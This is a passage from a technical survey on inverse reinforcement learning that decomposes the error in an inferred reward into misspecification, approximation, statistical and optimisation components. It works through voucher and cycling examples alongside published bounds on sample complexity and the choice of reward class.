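| Sample optimum | 1.50 | 58.7% | +0.50 | 0.0152 |
| Returned reward | 0.50 | 36.6% | −1.00 | 0.0373 |

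An analyst who arrived at 1.11 would predict this choice perfectly, as the analyst at the junction with eleven roads home matched the drivers' turns. But if the shop starts handing out both vouchers immediately, the delay factor no longer matters. The customer's log-odds become $2-1=1$, so she picks the better voucher 73 per cent of the time. The analyst's log-odds are only 0.11, which gives a prediction of 53 per cent. If the shop then replaced the small voucher with one worth 1.5, a planner using the analyst's estimate would choose it over the one worth 2.

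Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the reason to infer a reward, instead of copying the demonstrator's policy, is to use it in new environments.

### In prediction loss, the terms add up

To put the four components into one sum, the analyst must choose a common unit. Prediction loss is the obvious candidate, because the classical split uses it too. The starting point is $H(\pi^E)$, which is also the loss of the true reward under the demonstrator's real behavioural rule:

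$$L(\tilde r_N)-H(\pi^E)=\underbrace{L(r_m)-H(\pi^E)}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{L(r_{\mathcal R})-L(r_m)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{L(r_N)-L(r_{\mathcal R})}_{\text{statistical}}+\underbrace{L(\tilde r_N)-L(r_N)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

As in the classical split, the intermediate losses cancel and only the optimisation error can be negative. The sum holds for each sample, not just on average. For the vouchers, the terms are 0, 0.0012, 0.0140 and 0.0221, which add up to 0.0373.

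The optimisation term is measured in expected loss, as Bottou and colleagues note. A fitting procedure works on the sample loss, so the analyst would not see this term on her screen during fitting. On the 100 recorded choices, the loss at the returned value of 0.5 is 0.112 higher than at the sample optimum. The difference in expected loss on new choices is only 0.022, because "later" is overrepresented in the sample.

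The misspecification term is zero because 1.11 predicts the choices perfectly, although a wrong delay factor accounts for much of the mistake about the voucher. Hong and colleagues instead measure model error by comparing the demonstrator's real action probabilities with those that the assumed model predicts for the *true* reward. At $x=2$ the analyst's model predicts "later" 69 per cent of the time instead of the actual 50, and the divergence is 0.078. This measure detects the wrong delay factor, but computing it requires knowing the true reward.

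### In reward distance, errors can cancel

If the analyst cares about the reward itself, she needs a distance $d$ between rewards. Euclidean distance and STARC both satisfy the triangle inequality, so a detour through intermediate points is never shorter than the direct route:

$$d(r^*,\tilde r_N)\le d(r^*,r_m)+d(r_m,r_{\mathcal R})+d(r_{\mathcal R},r_N)+d(r_N,\tilde r_N).$$

For the vouchers, the distances on the right are 0.89, 0.11, 0.5 and 1.0, which add up to 2.5, while the actual error is 1.5. The signed steps add up to the actual error (−0.89 − 0.11 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5), but distances ignore direction, so the third step is added instead of partly cancelling the others. With more than one unknown reward, the steps can also point in unrelated directions, so that they neither fully reinforce nor fully cancel one another.

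Suppose the search had started at 3.0, moved down and run out of time at 2.0. The optimisation error would then be +0.5 and the steps would sum to zero, so the returned reward would be exactly right, even though the delay factor is wrong, the class is too coarse, the sample is misleading and the search stopped early. But it would predict the customer's choices worse than any other reward in the earlier table, with a loss 0.078 above the minimum.

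An analyst who didn't know she had been lucky might try to improve her method. She would probably first let the search finish, then collect more data, and then pay for software that can store any value of $x$.

| Stage | x | Distance from the true reward | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search stops early | 2.00 | 0 | 0.0780 |
| Search finishes | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.0152 |
| Unlimited data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0012 |
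| Any value of x allowed | 1.11 | 0.89 | 0 |

Each change improves her predictions of the customer's choices, so she cannot tell from those choices that the inferred reward has become less accurate. The first two changes make it worse, and after all three it is much worse than when she started.

The analyst can't count on errors cancelling like this. Upper bounds on the four distances still give a valid upper bound on the total, though it may be far too large. The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound, because the total can't be smaller than any one of the distances minus the sum of the other three. If the misspecification error is 0.89 and the other three add up to 0.1, the returned reward is off by at least 0.79. The other errors can therefore cancel the misspecification error only if their sum is comparably large. With plenty of data, a rich class and a reliable optimiser, the analyst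 is left with roughly the full misspecification error.

### Where approximation ends and misspecification begins

The same practical failure can often be classed as either approximation or misspecification error, so the chain needs a convention. Here, limits on which rewards the learner can represent count as approximation error, and false assumptions about the demonstrator count as misspecification error. For example, it is approximation error if cyclists care about scenery and the reward class has no term for it, but misspecification error if the analyst wrongly assumes that they know about the river path. Error from a planner that solves the decision problem only approximately also counts as approximation error, even though it distorts predicted behaviour much as a wrong behavioural model would.

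In the definition of $r_m$, "all rewards" means every function of the states and actions as the analyst has described them. Suppose a cyclist avoids hills only when she is tired, and the analyst doesn't record tiredness. No function of location and direction can express that preference, so a larger network won't find it. The analyst could treat the missing variable as a limit on the reward class, which is approximation error, or as a false assumption about what the cyclist responds to, which is misspecification. Either choice is defensible, but the analyst has to decide before assigning sizes to the errors. If the analyst chooses approximation, "all rewards" must also include rewards that depend on tiredness.

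Other authors use these terms for different gaps. In White's sense, a model is misspecified whenever the truth lies outside the family, which covers both approximation and misspecification as defined here. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) assumes that the true reward lies in the reward class, and calls a problem misspecified when the demonstrator's policy is not one the learner can express. Teaching a robot whose arm is clumsier than its human teacher's would be a misspecified problem in that sense, even if the analyst understood the teacher perfectly.

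The size of a misspecification error also depends on the distance used to measure it. If the demonstrator is half as sensitive to reward as the learner thinks, every inferred reward is half its true size, which is an error in Euclidean distance but not in STARC distance. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds the condition that the class must contain the rescaled reward. If the demonstrator is much more consistent than assumed, the best-fitting reward may be larger than the class allows, and part of the discrepancy becomes approximation error.

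For imperfect demonstrators, the same work assumes more broadly that a single reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment considered. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour, apart from the usual statistical error. The voucher customer violates this assumption because, under the analyst's model, her choices imply $x=1.11$ when there is a month's delay and $x=2$ when there is none.

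### Which gaps published results cover

A theorem about "the error in the inferred reward" may concern only part of the chain. Skalse and Abate study misspecification alone. They assume that the learner learns the demonstrator's policy exactly, and that the true reward and the learned reward are both in the class. Having the true reward in the class doesn't rule out approximation error, as the voucher example shows, but they also require that some reward in the class reproduce the observed policy, which does. Their framework accounts for finite samples only indirectly, as one reason the learner's inferred policy may differ slightly from the real one.

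Hong and colleagues measure the squared distance between the parameters of the true reward and those of a reward fitted to a finite set of demonstrations. They assume that maximum likelihood with the *correct* behavioural model would recover the true reward from the same data. The assumption is meant to set ambiguity aside, but as written it also removes the sampling noise that this distance would ordinarily include. It fails for the 100 voucher choices, where 60 choices of "later" imply $x=2.81$ rather than the true value, even with the correct delay factor of 0.5 and no restriction on $x$.

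Other results measure error from a later point in the chain. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the error in a reward's parameters from a reference point, usually the parameters with the lowest expected loss, which correspond to $r_{\mathcal R}$. An estimate can therefore have almost no error in this sense and still be far from what the demonstrator wants. The distance is naturally weighted by the curvature of the loss at the reference point, so an error counts for more in directions where it would change the predicted behaviour more. For the vouchers, with $x$ unrestricted, the loss rises by about 0.1 times the squared distance from 1.11. A mistake of 0.5 in $x$ raises the loss by only about 0.025, which is why 100 choices leave so much room for error.

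*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* also considers only error within the assumed model. Its method estimates the demonstrator's policy and then recovers a reward from it. Its bounds separate the error in the estimated policy from the error in solving the equations that link reward to value. These two errors don't match statistical, approximation and optimisation error one to one. For example, the error in the estimated policy can include both statistical error, from a small sample, and approximation error, if the class of policies being fitted doesn't include the right one.

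### The order of the chain matters

The chain introduces the analyst's difficulties one at a time: the wrong behavioural model, then the limited class, then the finite sample, then the imperfect search. A different order gives different components. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023) met the same problem in image recognition. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* studies systems in which one network learns to represent images without labels and a simple classifier then learns from labelled examples. They split the error into four parts by comparing a series of settings, each with one more limitation than the last. They note that adding the limitations in a different order gives a different decomposition, and they chose an order whose components are easier to estimate.

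In the voucher example, suppose we restrict $x$ to multiples of 0.5 while keeping the correct delay factor. The best reward in the class is then the true one, 2.0, so approximation error is zero. Switching to the wrong delay factor lowers the best value in the class to 1.0, so misspecification error is −1.0 instead of −0.89. We could also switch to the wrong delay factor only after drawing the sample. With the correct factor, the best multiple of 0.5 for 60 choices out of 100 is 3.0, so statistical error is +1.0. Switching to the wrong factor then lowers the estimate from 3.0 to 1.5.

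| Order in which the faults enter | Misspecification | Approximation | Statistical | Optimisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, class, sample, search | −0.89 | −0.11 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Class, model, sample, search | −1.00 | 0 | +0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Class, sample, model, search | −1.50 | 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

Statistical error doubles in the last row because the choices of a customer who discounts heavily provide less information about the delayed voucher. A change of 1 in $x$ shifts her log-odds by 0.5, compared with 0.9 under the analyst's assumption, so the same chance variation in the sample changes the estimate of $x$ by more. As a result, if the analyst lets her search finish and then corrects the delay factor without collecting more data, her estimate goes from 1.5 to 3.0, and its distance from the truth rises from 0.5 to 1.0.

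None of these orders is uniquely correct, and an experimenter who knows the true reward can average over them. Putting misspecification first is practical because the best reward in the class and the sample optimum are then both defined by the analyst's model, and only the misspecification step refers to the demonstrator's real behavioural rule. In the other two orders, the analyst would need to know that rule to measure her approximation error, and if she knew it, she would have no reason to use the wrong one.

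## Statistical error from finite demonstrations

To infer a reward from a record of behaviour, an analyst usually has to estimate both the demonstrator's policy and the transition rule. The simplest estimates are frequencies. If a cyclist reached a junction 50 times and took the hill road on 5 of them, the estimated probability of the hill road is 0.1. If the gate at the top was closed on one of those 5 rides, the estimated chance of a closed gate is 0.2. Both estimates would become exact with unlimited data, but the estimate for the gate is based on only five rides.

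In Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards of a soft-optimal demonstrator, an error in the log-probability of an action passes directly into the reward, while an error in a transition probability is multiplied by the value of the next state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives an example of how not knowing the transitions can mislead an agent. A human adviser would like the agent to find the treasure, but recommends another path because the treasure is very hard to reach. If the agent thinks all the paths are equally easy, it will conclude that she doesn't care much about treasure.

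### A bound for optimal demonstrators

Lindner and colleagues study a demonstrator who always acts optimally in an undiscounted task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Every reward that makes her behaviour optimal can be written as a value $V_h(s)$ for the current state $s$ at step $h$, minus the expected value of the next state, minus a penalty $A_h(s,a)$ if she never takes action $a$ in that state at that step.

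Suppose $r$ is such a reward, and the analyst has estimates $\hat\pi$ and $\hat P$ in place of the real $\pi^E$ and $P$. Extending a result that Metelli and colleagues published in 2021, Lindner and colleagues show that some reward $\hat r$ compatible with the estimates satisfies

$$|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|\le A_h(s,a)\,\big|\pi^E_h(a\mid s)-\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\big|+\sum_{s'}V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

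The penalty $A_h$ is the action's disadvantage, or how much worse it is than what the demonstrator does. If the analyst is wrong about whether the demonstrator takes an action nearly as good as her usual one, the mistake has little effect. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, one visit reveals it, and the policy term disappears.

The transition term multiplies the error in each transition probability by the value of the state it leads to. Suppose the cyclist can expect a further reward of 8 if the gate is open and 3 if it is closed. The gate is closed 10 per cent of the time, but the analyst estimates 20 per cent. The bound adds $8\times0.1$ and $3\times0.1$ to get 1.1. The analyst's inferred reward for the hill road is off by only $(8-3)\times0.1=0.5$, because the probability she wrongly takes from the open gate goes to the closed one, so only the difference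 in their values matters.

Both $V$ and $A$ can be as large as $(H-h)R_{\max}$, roughly all the reward still available in the remaining steps. Lindner and colleagues combine this limit with standard confidence intervals for frequencies and obtain an uncertainty for each entry of the reward:

$$C_h(s,a)=(H-h)R_{\max}\,\min\Big(1,\;2\sqrt{2\ell/n}\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state and step, and $\ell$ grows with the logarithm of $n$ and of the size of the problem. With no observations, the uncertainty stays at its maximum. For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 95 per cent confidence, it doesn't fall below the maximum until $n$ reaches about 200, and at $n=1000$ it is still 48 per cent of the maximum. These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is probably much smaller.

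The bound is more useful for showing how the need for data grows. If the analyst can sample the demonstrator's action and the next state anywhere she likes, then on the order of $H^5R_{\max}^2SA/\epsilon^2$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough for a policy that is optimal for the inferred reward to come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable value. Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. Doubling the task length $H$ multiplies the number of samples by 32, and halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 4.

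Lindner and colleagues show that an error in the inferred reward for a state affects performance only to the extent that the optimal policies for the true and inferred rewards visit that state with different frequencies, so an error about a state that is almost impossible to reach does little harm. Their algorithm, AceIRL, therefore explores where uncertainty about the reward matters most for plausible policies. An analyst with a fixed set of demonstrations can't choose where to explore, and has the most data on the states the demonstrator happened to visit most.

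### Why rare actions are costly

The reward inferred from a soft-optimal demonstrator depends on the logarithm of each action's probability, which is hard to estimate for rare actions. After $n$ visits to a state, the standard error of an estimated probability $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the approximate standard error of $\log p$, $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$.

| True probability | Standard error after 100 visits | Standard error of the logarithm after 100 visits | Visits needed to bring the latter to 0.1 |
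|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 9,900 |

The rarest action has the most accurate estimated probability but the least accurate estimated log-probability, and the table understates the error in the logarithm. There is a 37 per cent chance that the demonstrator never takes this action in 100 visits, which makes the estimated log-probability minus infinity, and an 18 per cent chance that she takes it exactly twice, which makes the estimate 0.69 too high. If she never takes it, any probability up to about 3 per cent is still plausible, so the log-probability could be anywhere below −3.5, and the analyst can't tell how much she dislikes the action.

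These errors hardly affect prediction. If the analyst estimates the probability of an action as 0.02 when it is 0.01, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.003. If she estimates it as 0.55 when it is 0.5, the divergence is 0.005. But the first mistake changes the log-probability by 0.69 and the second by only 0.10. More generally, very different rewards can produce nearly identical policies.

Analysts often set a floor on the estimated probabilities to avoid infinite logarithms. With a floor of 0.01, an action that never appears in the record gets a log-probability of −4.6, and with a floor of 0.001 it gets −6.9. The analyst's choice of floor therefore determines how strongly the demonstrator seems to dislike the action.

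### From policy error to reward error

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* recovers a soft-optimal demonstrator's reward in two stages. First, a classifier produces an estimate $\hat u$ of the demonstrator's action log-probabilities, $u=\log\pi$. The analyst then chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and fixes the average reward $g(s)$ that it earns in each state. Economists conventionally choose a $\mu$ that always takes one action, whose reward they fix at zero. In the second stage, the analyst uses regression to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the discounted total of $\hat u-g$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\mu$ afterwards. The inferred reward is $\hat Q(s,a)$, minus its average under $\mu$ in that state, plus $g(s)$.

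The analyst doesn't need an explicit model of the transitions, because the regression uses the next states in the record. Sampling error in the transitions therefore ends up in $\hat Q$. The error in the reward satisfies

$$\lVert r-\hat r\rVert\le\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}}\,\bigg\{\lVert Q-\hat Q\rVert+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\lVert u-\hat u\rVert\bigg\},$$

where each norm is a root mean square over the states and actions in the demonstrator's data. The bound is modular, in that an analyst can insert whatever guarantee she has for her classifier and her regression.

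The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because $Q$ adds up log-probabilities along the whole future path. If each is too high by 0.1, the total is too high by $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma=0.99$.

The constants $C$ are coverage coefficients, which measure how well the data cover what the reference policy $\mu$ would do. $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is the largest ratio of an action's probability under $\mu$ to its probability under the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator takes the reference action 1 per cent of the time, $C_{\mu/\pi}$ is 100. $C_{\text{cov}}$ multiplies this by two similar ratios for states, each at least 1. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound then multiplies the policy error by at least $10\times(1+9\times10)=910$. If $\mu$ is instead the demonstrator's own policy and the data come from its long-run distribution, the factor is 10.

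Simulations show the same pattern on a smaller scale. DeepPQR, an older method, learns part of its estimate only from the steps where the demonstrator takes the reference action, while the newer method uses all the steps. With 200 trajectories and the reference action in 16 per cent of steps, DeepPQR's mean squared error was 2.60 and the newer method's was 0.91. With 2,500 trajectories and the reference action in 25 per cent of steps, DeepPQR's error was 0.70 and the newer method's was 0.60.

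The paper also derives a rate from the bound. If every action has probability at least $\underline p$, the part of the bound due to policy estimation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\underline p\,n}$. Based on this factor alone, a minimum of 0.01 requires 100 times as much data as a hypothetical minimum of 1, about the same penalty as in the table above.

### How fast the error shrinks

Published rates differ depending on whether they measure error in predictions or in the reward. If the voucher customer's choices split evenly between "now" and "later", and $x$, the value of the delayed voucher, is unrestricted, the standard error in $x$ is 0.22 after fitting to 100 choices and 0.022 after fitting to 10,000. The average excess prediction loss falls from 0.005 to 0.00005. With a hundred times as much data, the error in the reward falls by a factor of 10 and the excess loss by a factor of 100,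 because the loss rises with the square of the distance from its minimum.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that excess loss shrinks as $1/n$ for rewards that are weighted sums of features, where earlier results gave only $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem doesn't require the demonstrator to visit all states regularly, and it holds even if the model is wrong, though the reward with the lowest loss may then be the wrong one.

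Without a fixed list of features, learning is much slower. Belomestny and colleagues allow a soft-optimal demonstrator's action values to be any smooth functions of $d$ continuous state variables. They fit the policy with a neural network and prove that the mean squared error in the reward shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\Big(\frac{\tau_{\text{mix}}}{N}\Big)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)},$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded steps and $\beta$ measures smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the functions have. With $\beta=2$, halving the root-mean-square error takes 8 times as much data for two state variables and 128 times as much for ten. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so no cleverer estimator can escape this growth without further assumptions.

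The mixing time $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ accounts for the similarity between neighbouring steps. A cyclist's position at one moment is close to her position a moment earlier, so a long ride contains less information than the same number of unrelated observations. If the influence of the starting state fades after about 50 steps, 10,000 recorded steps contain roughly as much information as 200 independent ones. The theorem assumes that this influence fades at a steady rate, that every action's probability is at least a fixed minimum, and that the analyst knows the discount factor and the weight on the entropy bonus.

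Unlike the modular bound, this rate has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, because the projection that picks out Belomestny and colleagues' least-squares reward cannot enlarge an error in the log-probabilities. But the analyst can compute that projection exactly only if she knows the transition rule and how often the demonstrator visits each state in the long run. When she has to estimate these, Belomestny and colleagues' bound includes a term proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 million at $\gamma=0.99$. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the bound guarantees little accuracy when the demonstrator is patient and the analyst doesn't know the environment.

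### States missing from the record

If the demonstrator never visits a state, the likelihood includes none of her choices there. Any reward reported for actions in that state comes from the analyst's prior, a penalty in the fitting procedure, or the way the network generalises. More demonstrations may help if the demonstrator can reach the state, but not otherwise.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise for rewards that are weighted sums of features. How much information an environment provides about a combination of weights depends on how much changing that combination would change the soft-optimal policy. The environment provides no information about changes that amount to potential shaping or changes at unreachable states. Sampling noise can still push the estimate in these directions, so the method removes them from the fit.

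In the remaining directions, the method gives an ellipsoidal confidence region, which is narrow where the demonstrations are informative and wide where they are not. The guarantee holds only once enough information has accumulated in every direction that the available environments can identify, and the required amount grows with the fourth power of the task's length. Before then, the estimate may be so far from the truth that the loss has a different curvature there, and the region could have the wrong shape. The same measure of information can guide data collection. Choosing the environment where the demonstrator's behaviour would be most informative gave equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods.

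### Measuring statistical error without the true reward

An analyst doesn't need to know the true reward to estimate how much her answer depends on the sample. The simplest method is the bootstrap. She draws trips from her record with replacement to make a new set of the same size, then fits a reward to it. She repeats this a few hundred times and looks at how much the fitted rewards vary. She should resample whole trips, because steps within a trip are related, and express every fitted reward in the same normalisation so that she doesn't mistake ambiguity for sampling error.

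The bootstrap fails where data are scarcest. An action that never appears in the record can't appear in a resample. If the analyst sets a floor of 0.01 on estimated action probabilities, every resample gives that action a log-probability of −4.6, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about it.

A learning curve shows whether more data would change the estimated reward. The analyst fits rewards to, say, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 trips and checks how far the estimate moves. She can also split the data in half and compare the two fitted rewards. If errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, the typical Euclidean distance between the two estimates is about twice the error of a fit to all the data. This comparison misses any bias that both halves share, such as bias from a penalty that pulls both estimates towards zero.

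Shared bias is a particular problem with flexible methods. Smoothing reduces the noise in a neural network's estimates but introduces bias. This bias may shrink more slowly than the noise, in which case an interval based on noise alone will be centred in the wrong place. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) corrects for this when estimating the value of a policy or a feature of a normalised reward. For a policy's value, the correction compares the estimated value at each recorded step with the estimated reward plus the discounted value of what came next. It averages the differences, giving more weight to steps that the policy under evaluation would take more often than the demonstrator did. Another term corrects for error in the estimated log-probabilities.

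In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the uncorrected estimate of a fixed policy's value had a bias of 0.082 and a standard deviation of 0.048. A 95 per cent interval using that standard deviation would contain the true value only about 60 per cent of the time. The correction reduced the bias to 0.014, and the corrected intervals contained the true value in 97.0 per cent of 300 runs. For a harder target, the value of an agent who adapts after losing some of its options, coverage was 94.3 per cent. With 2,500 trajectories, coverage for this target was only 90.0 per cent, too far below 95 per cent to be due to chance.

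The intervals require a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known discount factor, who takes every action with at least some minimum probability in every state. The error in the estimated log-probabilities must also shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. This is fairly mild, since it allows errors of about 0.1 at $n=10{,}000$, but a flexible learner may not achieve it when there are many state variables. Some other quantities must be estimated accurately too, though slow convergence in one can be offset by fast convergence in another.

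### What the intervals cover

A confidence interval for an inferred reward is an interval for the best-fitting reward under the analyst's assumptions or, if she has restricted the class of rewards, for the best-fitting reward in that class. For the voucher customer, that reward is 1.11, not the true value of 2. With 10,000 choices and an even split, the analyst's 95 per cent interval runs from 1.07 to 1.15. With 100 choices, of which 60 were "later", it runs from 1.12 to 2.01. The smaller sample's interval happens to include the true value, but with more data the interval would narrow around 1.11 and exclude it.

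Van der Laan and colleagues' application shows how much an assumption can matter in real data. They reanalyse 731 episodes of illness among employed people from a 1987 American survey. Each day, the person decided whether to go to work and whether to see a doctor. They set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero, and try three values for the discount factor because choices alone don't reveal it. The table shows the inferred reward, at the start of an illness, for staying at home without seeing a doctor.

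| Assumed daily discount factor | Estimated reward | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

With a discount factor of 0.90, the data are compatible with people being indifferent between working and staying at home, ignoring later consequences. With 0.95 or 0.99, people clearly prefer to stay at home. The estimate at 0.99 is twice the upper end of the interval at 0.90. Each interval accounts only for the uncertainty that would remain if its discount factor were correct.

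## Approximation error from limited reward classes and approximate planning

An analyst who infers rewards usually takes two shortcuts, both called approximation. She limits the rewards her program can represent, for example to weighted sums of travel time and metres climbed, which restricts the possible answers. She also computes only roughly how a person with a given reward would behave, because exact planning over a network of hundreds of millions of roads takes too long. This rough planning changes the assumed link between reward and behaviour.

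### Missing features

Suppose a cyclist chooses between a flat road and a hill road that climbs 100 metres and has a view. Relative to the flat road, the climb adds a reward of −1 and the view adds +2, so the hill road is better by 1. If she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=1$, she takes it 73 per cent of the time. The analyst's reward class has a weight for climbing but none for views, so the analyst infers that climbing 100 metres has a reward of +1. This model gives the hill road the correct total reward and predicts her choice probabilities exactly. The mistake matters only when the same climb has no view, where the analyst still predicts 73 per cent but the cyclist takes the hill road 27 per cent of the time.

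If the demonstrations include both hills equally often, no weight on climbing can fit them. The best weight is zero, which predicts 50 per cent on each hill and leaves the loss 0.111 above the minimum. A missing feature therefore worsens the fit only if it varies separately from the features the analyst recorded.

She could protect herself by including every feature she can think of. But a larger class needs more data, so she needs a way to decide how large to make it.

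### Choosing a class by structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation, a method from statistical learning, scores each candidate class of functions by its error on the sample plus a penalty for flexibility. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to classes of reward functions.

Their measure of error doesn't require a planner. Suppose the demonstrator's policy has adjustable parameters $\phi$, such as how sharply a driver steers back to the middle of the lane. If the policy is optimal for a reward $r$, no small change in $\phi$ can increase the expected reward, so the gradient of expected reward with respect to $\phi$ is zero. The analyst first estimates $\phi$ from the demonstrations, and then estimates the gradient from each recorded trajectory $i$:

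$$g_i(r)=\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r(s_k,a_k).$$

The first factor is the change in $\phi$ that would make the recorded action more likely, and the inner sum is the reward that followed. With $M$ trajectories and a loss $\ell$, such as the length of the gradient, the sample risk is

$$\hat\varepsilon(r)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\ell\big(g_i(r)\big).$$

The penalty comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. We attach a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$ to each data point $z_i$, find the function in the class $\mathcal F$ whose values best match the signs, and average over the random signs:

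$$\hat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

A class with only one function has complexity zero, because the random signs cancel on average. A class that can take any value between −1 and 1 at every point has complexity one. Qu and colleagues use the complexity of a reward class to derive a bound $R(\mathcal F)$ on the complexity of the corresponding gradient risks. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, with non-negative weights that add up to one, the complexity of the reward class at each step is at most $1/\sqrt M$ times the sum of the features' largest absolute values. Those values depend on the units, so measuring climbs in metres instead of kilometres multiplies that feature's contribution by a thousand. An analyst should therefore put the features on a common scale first.

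To run the algorithm, the analyst finds the reward with the lowest sample risk in each candidate class $\mathcal F_j$ and adds $2R(\mathcal F_j)$ to that risk. She then keeps the reward with the lowest total across all classes. The following made-up numbers show how her choice depends on the number of rides, assuming the sample risks stay the same as that number grows.

| Reward class | Sample risk | Penalty | Total, 25 rides | Total, 400 rides | Total, 1 million rides |
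|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 0.30 | $1/\sqrt M$ | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.301 |
| Minutes and climbing | 0.10 | $3/\sqrt M$ | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.103 |
| Fifty features | 0.08 | $10/\sqrt M$ | 2.08 | 0.58 | 0.090 |

With 25 rides, the analyst should use only minutes, even though this leaves out something cyclists care about. She should add climbing at 400 rides, and the fifty features are worthwhile only with more than 120,000 rides.

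Qu and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best available trade-off. Write $\varepsilon(r)$ for the risk with unlimited data, $\hat r$ for the selected reward and $C$ for the number of candidate classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\varepsilon(\hat r)\le\min_r\big\{\varepsilon(r)+4R(\mathcal F_{j(r)})\big\}+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4(C+1)/\delta)}{2M}},$$

where $\mathcal F_{j(r)}$ is a class that contains $r$, and $c$ depends on the length of the task, the size of the rewards and the policy. Trying more classes is cheap. At 95 per cent confidence, going from 5 candidates to 500 increases the last term by about 31 per cent.

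One experiment tests the method on linear-quadratic control, a textbook problem in which the state changes linearly and the reward decreases with the squares of the state and the action. The smallest of the five nested reward classes has only linear terms. The second adds squares of the state, the third adds squares of the action, and the last two add cubes. The true reward is in the third class. The experiment used 1,000 trajectories and was repeated 50 times. On average, the sample risk fell until the third class and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising, so the third class had the lowest total. In a few trials, the method selected one of the two smaller classes.

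This is an easy test, because the true reward is in one of the candidate classes and the policy has the right form. In harder problems, a low risk doesn't show that a class contains the true reward, because the gradient is also zero on average for a constant reward and for the negative of the true reward, under which the demonstrator's policy is a local minimum. The restriction on the weights excludes some of these false solutions, but not a feature that has the same value everywhere. When $\ell$ is the length of the gradient, the risk is positive even for the true reward, because a single trajectory gives a noisy gradient. The analyst can therefore only compare classes with one another.

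Qu and colleagues associate "estimation error" with the empirical risk and "approximation error" with the Rademacher complexity when they introduce their method. This reverses the standard usage, which they follow a paragraph earlier.

### Approximating the value function

Economists have developed cheaper alternatives to solving the soft-optimal planning problem exactly for every candidate reward, and Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show how these relate to maximum causal entropy. All of the methods they compare predict actions from a value of the form

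$$Q^{\tilde\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q^{\tilde\pi}(s',a')-\log\tilde\pi(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where the demonstrator takes action $a$ now and follows the policy $\tilde\pi$ afterwards. The methods differ in their choice of $\tilde\pi$. In the exact method, $\tilde\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy for the candidate reward, so the analyst has to recompute it at every update. The conditional choice probability method, which Hotz and Miller published in 1993, uses an estimate of the demonstrator's own policy from the record. That estimate doesn't depend on the reward. The analyst can therefore calculate once how often $\tilde\pi$ leads from each state to each other state, and every later update is a matrix multiplication. Nested pseudo-likelihood, from Aguirregabiria and Mira in 2002, starts in the same way but then uses the fitted policy as the new $\tilde\pi$ and fits again, usually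 for fewer than ten rounds.

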